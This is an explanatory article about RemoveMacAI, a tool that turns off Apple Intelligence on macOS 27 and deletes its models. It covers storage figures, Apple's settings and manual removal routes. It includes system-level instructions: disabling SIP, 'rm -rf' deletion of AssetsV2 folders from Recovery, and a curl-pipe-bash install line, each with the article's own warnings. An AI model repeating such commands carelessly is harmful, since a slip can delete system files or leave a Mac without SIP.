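# RemoveMacAI: deleting Apple Intelligence models from a Mac

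## What RemoveMacAI is and why it appeared

RemoveMacAI is a free program that turns off Apple Intelligence, Apple's built-in AI features, deletes the AI models that macOS has downloaded for them, and stops macOS from downloading them again. The developer Om Lahore wrote it and publishes the source code on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. It runs on macOS 27 Golden Gate, which Apple released on 14 September 2026, and needs a Mac with Apple silicon, meaning Apple's own processors. Every Mac that runs macOS 27 has Apple silicon, because macOS 26 was the last version for Intel Macs.

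Earlier versions of macOS had one setting that turned off all of Apple Intelligence. macOS 27 has no such setting, and the models stay on the disk even after the owner disables the features that use them, as Zorz explained in *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models* (2026). The models take up about 12 GB on a typical Mac. On the project's GitHub page (omlahore, *RemoveMacAI*), Lahore describes the tool as "One command, fully reversible." That is fair, except that the revert command restores only the previous settings, and macOS has to download a deleted model again when a feature next needs it.

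Some of the press coverage oversold the tool. *Mac Users Are Nuking Every Trace of Apple AI on Their Machines* (Landymore, 2026) repeats its headline's claim in the text, but the tool doesn't remove quite everything. Zorz noted that dictation keeps working because it is a separate setting and its speech models remain on the disk. A process named Siri also keeps running, because in macOS 27 the window for Spotlight, the Mac's built-in search, runs under that name. Finding that process after using the tool doesn't necessarily mean the user did anything wrong.

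### From a Terminal command to an app

Lahore had put the code on GitHub by 4 October 2026 and explained it in a post on r/MacOS, a Mac forum on Reddit. Press coverage began on 5 October. Nicolas (2026) wrote about the tool in *RemoveMacAI*, published at noon local time on the German Apple site ifun.de. About an hour later, MacRumors published *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026), the report that spread the news. By the afternoon, the technology forum Slashdot was quoting the MacRumors report at length.

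At that point RemoveMacAI was a command-line tool. The user pasted a line into Terminal, the Mac's window for typed commands, and answered a few prompts. By 7 October Lahore also offered an app with buttons and menus, according to AppleInsider's *You can turn off & delete Apple Intelligence with an app now* (2026). Alex Blake tried the app for TechRadar's *I tried the new Mac app that helps you ditch Apple Intelligence* (13 October) and called it essentially a wrapper for the command. The app helps users see what they are about to delete more easily, and it includes a tutorial. Blake thought the Terminal version had turned some people away, and reasonably so, since a line of unknown code in Terminal can do a great deal of damage.

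The tool's scope grew within its first week or so. By 11 October, the project's description also included turning off analytics, ads and pop-ups. The articles of 5 October describe the earlier, narrower tool, so they may not list all its features.

Accounts differ slightly on when this began. Blake wrote that the command first became popular in late September. Lahore may well have had something online by then, but the wide attention came later. In September, two German sites, ifun.de and MacTechNews, described ways to delete Apple's models that required the user to switch off a macOS safeguard first. RemoveMacAI's main attraction is that it doesn't require this, and it would be odd for both sites to have missed it if it was already popular.

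By 10 October Lahore's Reddit post had more than a thousand upvotes, and the GitHub project had nearly 2,000 stars and dozens of forks, by Landymore's count. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy made by another programmer, usually to modify it. These counts show unusual interest in a utility that was about a week old and did nothing on older versions of macOS, but they don't measure how many people ran it.

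### What sits on the disk, and what guards it

Apple Intelligence is a brand name for a varied set of features. The University of Wisconsin–Madison help page *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* lists Writing Tools, which rewrite and proofread text; notification summaries; Genmoji, which are custom emoji made from a description; and a link from Siri to ChatGPT. Apple Intelligence also includes Image Playground, which generates pictures, and Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant in macOS 27.

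The university calls these "on-device" features, which is true of many but not all of them. Apple Intelligence handles some requests on the Mac and sends others to Apple's servers, and the ChatGPT extension passes requests to OpenAI. Any feature that runs on the Mac needs its model stored there. A model is a large file of numbers produced by training. *Apple Intelligence frisst Speicherplatz* ("Apple Intelligence devours storage space"; MacTechNews, 2026) reported that macOS 27 downloads a language model so that it can run as many AI functions as possible locally, including Siri AI. MacTechNews praised this approach for privacy, because less data leaves the machine. But the models take up disk space, and the language model is only one of them. Nicolas's list of the models that RemoveMacAI deletes also includes ones for image generation, Genmoji, spatial photos (which add depth to a flat picture),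 the Clean Up tool in Photos and code completion in Xcode, Apple's program for software developers.

Freeing up storage is a more straightforward reason to use RemoveMacAI than protecting privacy, particularly on the cheaper MacBooks with 256 GB. So is plain irritation. One Reddit user whom Landymore quoted was sad "that you have to debloat macOS like Windows." Privacy is still a common explanation for the tool's success. Landymore wrote of "privacy-minded" Mac users, and some of Lahore's users surely are. But an on-device model is the private part of Apple Intelligence, so deleting it does not by itself keep any data from leaving the Mac. Turning off the ChatGPT extension, which RemoveMacAI also does, comes closer to that.

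macOS does not treat the models as ordinary files that one can drag to the Trash. The asset service, a part of the system that downloads, stores and removes optional system files, looks after them. It handles other things as well, such as extra fonts and dictionaries. Around the system's own files stands System Integrity Protection, or SIP, a safeguard that stops even an administrator from changing them. SIP exists mainly to keep malicious software out, but it also keeps out a Mac's owner with a perfectly good reason to delete something. To switch it off, the owner has to restart the Mac in its recovery mode. The method that ifun.de described in September involved exactly that, Nicolas recalled: start in recovery, disable SIP for a while and remove the models.

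RemoveMacAI leaves SIP on. It prompts the user to approve a configuration profile, a file of settings that macOS enforces once installed. Companies and schools use these profiles to manage their computers, and Apple provides restriction keys that each forbid one feature. In June 2026 an administrator asked on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, whether an organisation could permit the on-device features while blocking anything that goes to the cloud. An Apple product manager replied that no such option existed, but that organisations could manage or turn off individual features. Lahore's profile applies those restrictions to a privately owned Mac. The asset service then removes the models, and the profile redirects any new download of them to a closed port on the Mac itself, so the download fails.

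Accounts differ on how RemoveMacAI deletes the models. According to the MacRumors text in Slashdot's *Mac Users Reclaim 12GB+ of Storage With Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026), the tool switches off the asset service. Zorz and Nicolas both wrote that it works through the service, which makes more sense. RemoveMacAI does not touch protected files directly, so it needs a working service to delete them. If the service were off, there would also be no downloads to redirect.

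Deleting Apple's on-device language model can also affect people who never use Apple's own AI features. Other developers' apps can use the model through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. A note-taking app, for example, can use it to summarise a page without the developer having to supply a model or pay for a server. Such apps lose that ability when the model is deleted, even though they do not carry the Apple Intelligence name.

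### How the master switch disappeared

Apple Intelligence came to the Mac in October 2024, in an update to macOS Sequoia (version 15). It was opt-in, so users had to turn it on in System Settings and then wait, connected to a network, while the models downloaded. They could turn it off with the same toggle.

Version 15.3, released in early 2025, began turning the features on by default during setup or after an update, and anyone who didn't want them had to turn them off. Complaints soon appeared on Apple's own support forum. In the thread *How to completely remove Apple Intelligence (from a MacBook Pro)*, an iPad owner wrote in February 2025 that an update had installed the features already turned on, and another user was upset that a system update had added features they never intended to use. "I turn it off, and every subsequent update turns it back on again," wrote a member of the forum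 run by the Apple newsletter TidBITS, in *Apple Intelligence to Be Enabled on All Compatible Devices*. Another member replied that every update requiring a restart did this, before the owner could get to the setting. These individual reports don't show how often this happened, but they suggest that for some people turning the features off had become a chore well before Apple removed the switch.

One participant in the TidBITS discussion anticipated that Apple might drop the Apple Intelligence switch in a future version. They argued that Apple Intelligence was a collection of largely unrelated features, and that Continuity, the set of features that link a Mac to an iPhone or iPad, had no single switch either. Someone replied that people would want one for Continuity too if it took up 7 GB and falsely announced the deaths of public figures, a dig at the mistakes in Apple's news summaries.

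In macOS 26 (Tahoe), a Mac owner could still turn off Apple Intelligence entirely. Tom's Guide's *How to disable Apple Intelligence features on macOS* recommended this to people who preferred to use AI through an app or a website, noting that it would free some storage and was easy to undo. MacTechNews reported that switching Apple Intelligence off was enough to delete its data. Apple's own switch therefore already gave Tahoe users, in one click, most of what RemoveMacAI now provides.

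The change came to light in June 2026, when Apple released the first test versions of its next operating systems. *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27*, published by the Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário, shows iPhone settings screens with the switch in iOS 26 and without it in the first beta of iOS 27. The site's author had regarded Apple Intelligence as entirely optional until then, although forum complaints from the previous year and a half suggest otherwise, and still hoped Apple would reverse course. iPhone testers described the same change in the MacRumors forum thread *deleting apple intelligence on ios27*. One said they were never given a choice, because the models downloaded automatically once the phone was set up and could not be disabled or deleted afterwards. Another hoped the toggle would return in a later beta.

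Some Mac users had concerns besides storage space that summer. Manual do Usuário's author, whose Mac has 8 GB of memory, expected the models to leave less of it for everything else. The site also relayed a complaint from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, who was used to starting Google searches from Spotlight. Spotlight had previously returned a short, predictable list, but with Siri AI it tried to answer the query itself, with help from Google's Gemini model. People who searched this way would find the AI much harder to ignore than a separate feature such as the emoji generator, because it was now part of the search box.

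When macOS 27 went on general release in September, the models were installed automatically, and the switch for turning off all the AI features at once had not returned. Users could only turn off Siri AI and various other features one at a time, as Apple's guide describes. German users had another reason to complain because, as Nicolas noted, Siri AI officially supports only English, though most of the other features work in German. On 20 September, the Mac technical blog eclecticlight.co asked whether the AI features were worth the disk space and whether there could be a single switch for all of them.

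Instructions for removing the models by hand were already circulating. MacTechNews advised most people against following them because they required disabling SIP, and doubted that the changes would survive the next system update. Nicolas's article on Lahore's tool appeared less than two weeks later. In the first comment, a reader who had apparently been putting off macOS 27 wrote that one could now seriously think about updating.

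## How much disk space the models take

Deleting the models from a Mac on macOS 27 will probably free about 12 to 14 GB, although System Settings may show twice that much under Apple Intelligence. Published figures range from 8 GB to more than 30 GB, partly because some Macs get larger models and partly because people have measured different things.

### The published figures

Apple's support document gives two limits for Macs, as MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence is eating up to 30GB on some Macs* (2026) reported. A Mac with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory needs up to 14 GB of storage for the latest features. Other compatible Macs need up to 8 GB. A Mac has to meet both conditions to fall in the 14 GB group, so an M3 MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory belongs in the lower one, as does any M1 or M2 Mac. (MacTechNews gave the threshold as M4, which seems to be a slip.)

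*This tool frees up Apple Intelligence storage on macOS* (Mendes, 2026) gives the limit on macOS 26 as 7 GB. Apple's stated requirement has therefore doubled on newer Macs but risen by only 1 GB on an M1 or M2.

On 23 September, MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026) reported Macs well over these limits. The readings came from the Apple Intelligence line on the Storage page of System Settings. Van Genabith's *Apple Intelligence* (2026), on the German site Apfelpage, matched most of these readings to the chip in each Mac.

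In *Apple*, a post on his blog Pixel Envy, Nick Heer (2026) added up the sizes of the folders that hold models on his own Mac and got about 18 GB.

RemoveMacAI is supposed to free 12 to 13 GB of disk space. This figure measures the space recovered, so it may differ from the other two measurements.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 GB | Apple's requirement on macOS 26 | Mendes |
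| Up to 8 GB | Apple's requirement on macOS 27, older chips or less than 12 GB of memory | MacDailyNews |
| Up to 14 GB | Apple's requirement on macOS 27, M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory | MacDailyNews |
| About 14 GB | Storage page, M1 MacBook Air and MacBook Neo | Ars Technica, via MacDailyNews |
| 14.29 GB | Storage page, macOS 27.0.1, Mac not named | Nicolas |
| 20.67 GB | Storage page, Mac mini with M4 Pro | MacRumors, via MacDailyNews |
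| 22.42 GB | Storage page, M3 MacBook Air, fresh install of a late beta | Ars Technica, via MacDailyNews |
| 24.35 GB | Storage page, MacBook Pro with M3 Pro | Reddit user, via MacDailyNews |
| 30.16 GB | Storage page, release candidate of macOS 27, Mac not named | Reddit user, via MacDailyNews |
| About 18 GB | Model folders added together on one Mac | Heer |
| About 12 GB | Space RemoveMacAI frees | Zorz |
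| About 13 GB | Space RemoveMacAI frees | AppleInsider |

The figure that made the headlines, more than 30 GB, has the least evidence to support it. It comes from a Reddit user's screenshot of a release candidate, the near-final version that Apple gives to testers. It may not be a one-off, since The Eclectic Light Company's *AI* page lists a post from 20 September titled "Is AI worth 30 GB?", but most readings are well below it.

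The figures for RemoveMacAI aren't very solid either. The MacRumors report quoted by Slashdot gave roughly 12 GB, depending on which models a Mac has, and added that some users had reclaimed much more. TechRadar ran Blake's trial of the app under a headline saying it had saved him 12 GB, but another version of the headline presents that saving only as the app's claim. Careful before-and-after measurements from several Macs would be more reliable.

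### Why the numbers differ

Differences in chip and memory explain a good part of the spread. Macs in the 14 GB group can run AFM 3 Core Advanced, a more capable on-device model than other Macs get. Ars Technica's readings suggest how much difference this makes, because one publication took them all. Its M3 MacBook Air showed about 8 GB more than either its M1 MacBook Air or its MacBook Neo, which is reasonably close to the 6 GB difference between Apple's two limits.

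But the larger model can't explain why Macs without it also exceed their limit, as van Genabith pointed out. The M1 MacBook Air and the MacBook Neo should need no more than 8 GB, but both showed about 14 GB, roughly 6 GB too much. The M3 MacBook Air was about 8 GB over its limit. Since the excess is similar in both groups, the Storage page may include something on every Mac that Apple leaves out of its requirement. Nobody has identified what that would be.

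One experiment suggests that the Storage page shows more space than an owner can recover. AppleInsider's *How to remove Apple Intelligence models & reclaim storage in macOS 27* describes deleting the main model folder by hand. MacDailyNews reported that in the test, the Apple Intelligence line fell by about 24.5 GB, from 27.59 GB to 3.07 GB. The Mac's available space rose by only about 14 GB, more than 10 GB less than that drop.

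Double counting could produce a gap like that, because Apple's file system lets two files share the same disk space, and software that adds up file sizes counts the shared part twice. This is a guess, and the test covered only one Mac. Still, the 14 GB that AppleInsider recovered matches Apple's upper limit and is close to the 12 or 13 GB that people quote for RemoveMacAI. For someone deciding whether to delete the models, these figures are a better guide than the one in System Settings.

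The remaining 3.07 GB also shows that the Apple Intelligence line covers more than the main model folder. Anyone who adds up folders, as Heer did, will therefore get a total that depends on which ones they include. It is unclear whether the Storage page also counts the dictation models, which RemoveMacAI leaves in place.

Leftover older versions are another possible cause. A Mac could hold two versions of a model for a while if macOS downloads the new one before removing the old one, or fails to remove it. People who had installed one beta after another over the summer would be the most likely to have leftovers, which might account for the 30.16 GB reading. Leftovers are a weaker explanation for the other readings. Ars Technica took its 22.42 GB reading after a fresh install, when little or nothing should have remained from earlier versions.

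By late September, Apple had not explained why some Macs showed so much more than its stated limits, or whether the "up to 14GB" in its document is meant to match the figure in System Settings. Van Genabith noted that Apple gives the same 14 GB limit for its recent high-end iPhones, yet iPhones and iPads don't seem to exceed their limits by similar amounts. This suggests a cause specific to the Mac. The Mac has some models of its own, such as the one for code completion in Xcode, but there is no published figure for their size.

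All of these readings may also be out of date. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS 27* page lists the release of macOS 27.2 on 26 October and 27.2.1 on 9 November, and either update could have changed the models or how macOS counts them.

### The size of the whole system

The models are only part of what macOS keeps on the disk. Heer compared Ars Technica's measurements of the system files in two versions of macOS. They took up 18.4 GB in Sonoma, the 2023 version and the last one without Apple Intelligence, and 42.9 GB in macOS 27, an increase of 24.5 GB over three yearly upgrades.

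Heer did not attribute the whole increase to AI, because the model folders on his Mac came to only about 18 GB. If that figure held for Ars Technica's Mac, the models would account for nearly three quarters of the growth and other parts of macOS for the remaining 6.5 GB or so. If the models took up the 14 GB that AppleInsider recovered, their share would be a little over half. These estimates are rough because they mix measurements from different Macs. Neither Heer's post nor the Ars Technica totals he quoted show what the rest of the increase consists of.

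Deleting the 14 GB of models would leave macOS 27 at about 29 GB, still more than one and a half times what Sonoma needed. On Heer's Mac, the models alone occupy about as much space as the entire Sonoma system did.

### How to measure a Mac

The Storage page is the easiest place to look, even if it overstates what an owner can recover. Apple's *Optimise storage space on your Mac* gives the first part of the route, and MacDailyNews and MacTechNews the last step:

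1. Open the Apple menu and choose System Settings.
2. Click General in the sidebar, then Storage.
3. Wait for macOS to finish calculating the sizes.
4. Find macOS near the bottom of the list and click the information button (an "i") beside it.
5. Read the figure next to Apple Intelligence.

Anyone who plans to delete the models should first write down the Apple Intelligence figure and the available space on the whole disk. RemoveMacAI's status command can show what is still switched on, but the change in available space shows how much the owner has gained. It's best not to install or delete anything else between the before and after readings, because a single app update can easily change the available space by a gigabyte. The Eclectic Light Company also offers DeltaFree, a utility for measuring how free space changes over time.

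Removing Apple's models does not remove models from other companies. People who use Ollama or LM Studio, two apps for running AI models on one's own computer, may have several gigabytes on the disk for each model they have downloaded, according to CleanMyMac's *Can you delete Apple Intelligence data on Mac to free up storage?* CleanMyMac sells a program for clearing out such files, so it has an interest in people looking for them, but its advice to check is sound.

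### Why free space may not change at once

A successful deletion doesn't always free disk space immediately, usually because of a snapshot, a record of how the disk looked at one moment. A snapshot lets the owner recover earlier versions of files without copying every file, by keeping macOS from reusing the disk space they occupied. If someone deletes a 5 GB model that a snapshot covers, the model disappears from its folder, but its 5 GB stays occupied until macOS removes the snapshot.

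Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup system, makes a snapshot about once an hour when it is on and normally keeps each one for about a day. The simplest remedy is therefore to wait a day and measure again. To see whether snapshots are the cause, a user can list them in Disk Utility.

Purgeable space also complicates the measurement. macOS can clear this space by itself when it needs room, for instance by removing old snapshots or local copies of files that are also in iCloud. The Finder counts it as available, but Disk Utility shows it separately. After the models are deleted, one program may show the full gain while the other shows hardly any, so it makes sense to use the same program for the readings before and after deletion.

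Discrepancies of this kind long predate Apple Intelligence. In April 2020, eclecticlight.co published advice for people whose installers reported too little room on a disk that should have been half empty. The thread *CoreML model cache causes fake hard drive memory usage* on Apple's developer forum describes a closer parallel. A developer who was building many models with Core ML, Apple's software for running machine learning in apps, deleted the cached files on macOS 15.7.5 and found that the space didn't come back. This is one person's report, and the cause is unconfirmed.

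Snapshots might also explain the missing 10 GB in AppleInsider's test. If so, the Storage page may have been accurate, and the rest of the space would have become available later. MacDailyNews gave only one reading after the deletion. A second reading the next day could have helped show whether the missing space was freed later or had been counted twice.

### The share of a 256 GB drive

On a Mac with 256 GB of storage, the smallest size Apple sells, the main figures work out as follows:

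| Space taken | Share of 256 GB |
|---|---|
| 12 GB | 4.7% |
| 14 GB | 5.5% |
| 30 GB | 11.7% |

MacTechNews's figure of "almost ten percent" falls between the last two rows because the site started from the readings above 20 GB. Heer estimated that the whole system takes up around one-sixth of a 256 GB drive, which is correct for 42.9 GB, and he therefore called that amount of base storage stingy. His estimate may be a little high for a MacBook Neo, which gets the smaller set of models.

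Deleting the models helps most when a Mac has little free space. An owner with 10 GB free would more than double that by recovering 12 GB, which could be enough to install the next system update without clearing out files first. For many people the gain is modest. Someone with 100 GB free would barely notice it, and even the full 14 GB is only 1.4% of a 1 TB drive. Moving documents and photos to iCloud, which Apple recommends, could free more space than deleting the models and keeps every AI feature, though a large library will usually mean paying for iCloud storage.

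## What Apple's settings and manual deletion can do

No Apple setting in macOS 27 deletes the AI models. The settings turn off particular features, which may be enough for someone who is tired of summaries, but they don't free any disk space. An owner who wants the space back without using RemoveMacAI has to delete the model folders by hand, and macOS may download them again.

### Apple's settings in macOS 27

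Apple lists the features one at a time, and the controls sit partly in System Settings and partly in individual apps. CleanMyMac gives the routes to the main ones:

- **Siri AI:** System Settings > Siri > Turn Off Siri, then click again to confirm.
- **Notification summaries:** System Settings > Notifications > Summarize Notifications.
- **Message summaries:** Messages > Settings > Summarize Messages.
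- **Email summaries:** Mail > Settings > Viewing > Summarize Message Previews.

Apple's list also includes smaller items, such as personalised smart replies in Mail, voicemail suggestions in Phone and writing prompts in Journal. Going through them all is tedious, but Heer noted that macOS 27 has finer controls for individual features than earlier versions, where Apple's way of limiting access was Screen Time. Someone who likes smart replies but hates summaries is arguably better off than before.

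People who want Siri without Siri AI can use Siri Classic, the older assistant. To switch to it, they have to turn Siri off, then click Turn On Siri and choose Use Siri Classic.

Turning Siri off completely stops the assistant but probably leaves the rest of Apple Intelligence running. Over the summer, the blogger Michael Tsai wrote in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (2026) that he doubted his earlier statement that Apple had merged the two switches, so that turning off Siri would also turn off Apple Intelligence. After the release, MacTechNews reported that owners could turn off Siri but not the underlying AI framework. Anyone who doesn't want summaries or Writing Tools therefore needs to turn those off as well.

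Apple's strictest control is in Screen Time, which most people know as a way to limit what children do on a device, but adults can also apply it to themselves. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI am Mac* ("Siri AI on the Mac"), an owner can block Writing Tools, image creation and extensions such as ChatGPT under System Settings > Screen Time > Content & Privacy > Intelligence & Siri.

All these settings should stay as the owner left them, but they're worth checking after each update, given the complaints that macOS 15 updates kept turning Apple Intelligence back on.

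### Whether any setting removes the models

Nicolas wrote that switching off individual features does not automatically delete their model files, and MacTechNews found that neither the app settings nor Screen Time frees any disk space. MacDailyNews reported that turning Siri off does not free any either. A reader who commented on Nicolas's article still had more than 28 GB under Apple Intelligence after switching it off. There is no separate report on Siri Classic, the older assistant, but switching to it is unlikely to remove the models if turning Siri off entirely does not.

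According to CleanMyMac, Apple's support pages for macOS 15 and 26 said that turning off Apple Intelligence would remove the models, but the guide for macOS 27 doesn't say this and gives no instructions for deleting them. CleanMyMac suggests comparing the storage figures before and after changing the settings. This is easy to try but unlikely to free much space.

Companies and schools can use device management software to block many of the features but not to delete the models, as MacTechNews reported in October.

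On 7 October, ifun.de wrote that Apple still offered nothing comparable to RemoveMacAI and that an official delete function was pure speculation. Apple has updated macOS 27 since then. Before trying anything unofficial, an owner should install the latest update and look for a removal option under Siri in System Settings and beside Apple Intelligence on the Storage page, because an option from Apple would be safer than any of the methods below.

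### Deleting the model folders by hand

macOS keeps the models in `/System/Library/AssetsV2`, alongside other optional system files. Two folders matter most:

- `com_apple_MobileAsset_UAF_FM_GenerativeModels`
- `com_apple_MobileAsset_UAF_FM_Visual`

A MacBook Air owner looked inside both folders on macOS 26.0 and reported on Apple's support forum, in *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025), that the first held a language model and the second an image generator. Together with one companion file each, the folders took up 6.2 GB of the 9.24 GB that System Settings showed for Apple Intelligence.

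On 24 September 2026, AppleInsider explained how to delete the main folder, GenerativeModels, on macOS 27. The folder has to be deleted from Recovery, the small separate system a Mac can start from for repairs. Afterwards, the test Mac started normally, but System Settings still showed 3.07 GB under Apple Intelligence. The Visual folder may account for most of this, since the image generator and its companion file took up a little over 3 GB on the MacBook Air with macOS 26.0.

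The same day, a Japanese software blog published commands that remove both folders, in ソフトアンテナ's *macOS 27でAIモデルの強制ダウンロードを止める方法まとめ* (SoftAntenna, "Ways to stop the forced download of AI models in macOS 27"). With a backup and a check added, the procedure is:

1. Back up the Mac and shut it down.
2. Hold the power button until the startup options appear, then choose Options. Recovery may ask for an administrator's password.
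3. Open Disk Utility and mount the Data volume, then quit Disk Utility.
4. Open Terminal from the Utilities menu and enter `cd /Volumes/Data/System/Library/AssetsV2`.
5. Enter `ls -d com_apple_MobileAsset_UAF_FM*` to see which folders the next command will delete.
6. Enter `rm -rf com_apple_MobileAsset_UAF_FM*` and restart.

An error in step 4 or 5 is a reason to stop, because the `rm` command deletes files without asking for confirmation or moving them to the Trash. A stray space before the asterisk would make it delete everything in AssetsV2. A reader comment under MacRumors' *Bypass Siri AI Waitlist on macOS 27 Golden Gate Beta* reported that deleting the whole folder left the Dictionary app without any dictionaries.

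According to SoftAntenna, the owner needs an administrator's password but doesn't have to turn off SIP. SIP protects the files while macOS is running, but in Recovery the Mac runs a different system, whose Terminal already has full administrator rights.

### Stopping a new download

Deleting the folders doesn't set a preference against having the models, so macOS may install them again. MacDailyNews warned of this, and SoftAntenna relayed reports from users whose Macs downloaded the models again after a restart. Even if the models don't return at first, a later system update may restore them.

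SoftAntenna described two ways to prevent this, both from a Reddit discussion among beta testers. The owner should set up one of them before deleting anything.

The milder option is to turn Siri off and set it to a language that doesn't match the system's. On a Mac set to English (United States), for example, the owner might choose English (Ireland) for Siri. This probably works because Apple Intelligence required the two languages to match in earlier versions. Some users found that it held back the download, but it can also affect Siri on the owner's iPhone or iPad.

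The other is Low Data Mode, a network setting that tells macOS to put off downloads it considers nonessential. Some of the testers called it the only reliable method. It also interferes with macOS updates and iCloud syncing, a serious drawback if the aim is only to keep out one set of files. A Mac stores this setting separately for each Wi-Fi network, so a laptop could start the download as soon as it joins a different one.

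In late September, MacDailyNews called AppleInsider's method the only practical way to recover most of the space. RemoveMacAI appeared about ten days later. Unlike that method, it doesn't require Recovery, and it blocks the model downloads without delaying anything else. Manual deletion still suits someone who would rather type a few commands they understand than run a stranger's program, and who doesn't mind repeating the deletion.

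### The master switch in macOS 15 and 26

On earlier versions of macOS, turning off the master switch for Apple Intelligence should make all this unnecessary. Apple and the University of Wisconsin–Madison both told people that doing so would remove the models. When macOS 15.3 came out, MacRumors recommended it for this reason in *Save 7GB of iPhone Storage Just by Toggling This Switch*.

Turning the switch off worked for some people. In a MacRumors forum thread that maxoakland started, one user saw about 5 GB disappear from the Storage page a short while after doing so. The Finder also showed the space as available again, so it had actually been freed.

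The same advice did not remove the files for maxoakland. In February 2025, a participant in muguy's thread *How do I remove the new Apple Intelligence RootKit?* (2025) wrote that the files had grown since they disabled the feature. In *Apple Intelligence taking up storage space, even when it's turned off*, ZenMaster_ (2025) reported the largest figure, 12.5 GB on a new MacBook Pro running macOS 15.4.1. Updating to 15.5 made no difference.

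Some of the failures may have been delays. In *How do I remove Apple Intelligence permanently from macOS?* (chdsl, 2025), a thread on Apple's forum, another member replied that the space used would most likely shrink after switching off, but that no one could say how long this would take. Users could easily mistake a delay of hours or even days for a switch that does nothing. Such a delay can't explain ZenMaster_'s case, where more than two weeks passed between the two posts.

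Another possible explanation is that macOS removed the models only when someone switched the feature from on to off. The user who recovered 5 GB had done that, whereas maxoakland had never used the feature. Some Macs evidently downloaded the models anyway, as one owner of a new M4 Mac mini noticed after updating to 15.2, and people who had always left the feature off would have had no way to trigger the removal. The participant in muguy's thread doesn't fit this pattern, so it can't be the full explanation. Still, an owner on macOS 15 or 26 with leftover files could try turning the feature on, letting it finish downloading, and turning it off again.

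The failure reports with a known version all concern macOS 15, so the switch may have become more reliable in macOS 26, but the evidence is thin. In January 2026, Natkiwi (2026) asked on Apple's forum, in *Free up Apple Intelligence space on Mac and iPhone*, how to recover 10 GB and was told that no method existed. That contradicted Apple's instructions, which the person replying may not have known about.

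Someone who hasn't upgraded yet and mainly wants to keep the switch can also stay on macOS 26. ifun.de pointed out that this won't work indefinitely, because future Macs will support only versions with Apple Intelligence built in.

### The older workaround and the risk of disabling SIP

People whose files remained on macOS 15 turned to a workaround that TechIssuesToday had published by December 2024, crediting a Reddit user. It involved disabling SIP from Recovery, restarting into Recovery to delete the GenerativeModels folder, and then entering Recovery again to re-enable SIP. TechIssuesToday wrongly told readers to start Recovery by holding Command and R, which works on Intel Macs, but Apple Intelligence runs only on Apple silicon.

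Several of the people who reported back had poor results. One reader watched the folder return and grow to about 860 MB. Another found that the folder was gone but System Settings still showed 5 GB. In maxoakland's thread, the owner of an M4 Mac mini deleted the files using instructions found elsewhere, but macOS downloaded them again at the next start.

A similar guide for macOS 27 was on GitHub by 23 September 2026. Nicolas reported that it covers both model folders, which together take up about 8.44 GB, and considered it a technical workaround rather than a usable way to delete the models. The process was probably longer than necessary, because TechIssuesToday's readers were already in Recovery when they deleted the folder, and SoftAntenna's account suggests they could have done so with SIP on.

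Disabling SIP removes a limit on every program, including those the owner doesn't know about. Normally, malware that has an administrator's password still can't change protected system files or tamper with Apple's programs while they run. Without SIP, it could, for example, edit the database where macOS records which apps may use the camera or microphone, and so give itself permission. The core of macOS is protected separately because it is on a sealed part of the disk, but malware can spy on someone without altering it.

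Streedain (2024) similarly warned that disabling SIP temporarily compromises the Mac's security. The warning was in a guide to unlocking Apple's image generator in the first beta of macOS 15, before Apple had made it available.

If the owner turns SIP back on within a few minutes, an attack in that time is unlikely. The greater danger is forgetting to do so, since a Mac without SIP looks and behaves much like any other. Anyone who has followed one of these guides can check by entering `csrutil status` in Terminal. If SIP is disabled, entering `csrutil enable` in Recovery's Terminal turns it back on.

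### The routes compared

The space figures in this table come from individual Macs or small numbers of reports, so an owner may get more or less.

| Route | Effect on features | Space freed | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off features one by one (macOS 27) | Stops the chosen features | None | Should last; check after updates |
| Siri Classic (macOS 27) | Replaces Siri AI with the older assistant | Probably none | Should last; check after updates |
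| Turn Siri off (macOS 27) | Stops Siri; other AI features remain | None | Should last; check after updates |
| Screen Time (macOS 27) | Blocks Writing Tools, image creation and extensions | None | Should last; check after updates |
| Delete the folders in Recovery (macOS 27) | Stops features that need the deleted models | About 14 GB in one test | Often not, unless the owner also blocks the download |
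| Master switch (macOS 15 and 26) | Turns off all of Apple Intelligence | About 5 GB in one report; none in others | Some updates turned it back on |
| Delete the folder with SIP disabled (macOS 15) | Stops features that need the deleted models | Up to about 5 GB; none for some | Often not; macOS downloaded the files again |
| RemoveMacAI (macOS 27) | Turns off Apple Intelligence, except any features the owner keeps | About 12 GB | Designed to block new downloads until the owner reverts it |

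## Running RemoveMacAI step by step

Most steps in a RemoveMacAI run don't change the Mac. The owner can check its current state, list the features and preview the removal without deleting any models. Changes start only when the owner confirms the removal and approves a configuration profile in System Settings.

There are only a few commands to learn. ソフトアンテナ's *Apple Intelligence削除ツール「RemoveMacAI」登場、便利だけどリスクあり* (SoftAntenna, "Apple Intelligence removal tool RemoveMacAI arrives, handy but risky") listed them on 6 October:

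| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `removemacai status` | Shows which features are on and how much disk space the models take |
| `removemacai features` | Lists the feature names that `--keep` accepts |
| `removemacai off --dry-run` | Shows the changes without making them |
| `removemacai` | Shows the current state, then turns Apple Intelligence off |
| `removemacai off --keep <features>` | Turns off everything except the named features |
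| `removemacai revert` | Undoes all the changes RemoveMacAI has made |

The space before each pair of hyphens matters. It is missing on SoftAntenna's page, so commands copied from there will probably fail.

### Choosing the app, Homebrew or the install script

The app suits most people because it needs no typed commands and shows all the choices in one window. Papp (2026), in *One-stop Tool Shows Apple Intelligence The Door*, praised the tool for clearly explaining what each setting or preset (a ready-made selection of settings) will change and what the owner will lose. Since RemoveMacAI now also deals with analytics, ads and pop-ups, anyone who only wants to remove the AI should check what a preset includes before applying it.

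Homebrew is a free program that installs and updates other software from Terminal. It suits people who already use it, since they can update RemoveMacAI along with their other Homebrew software, but it isn't worth installing just for RemoveMacAI.

The install script needs only a single line in Terminal, which has this form:

```
curl -fsSL <address of install.sh> | bash
```

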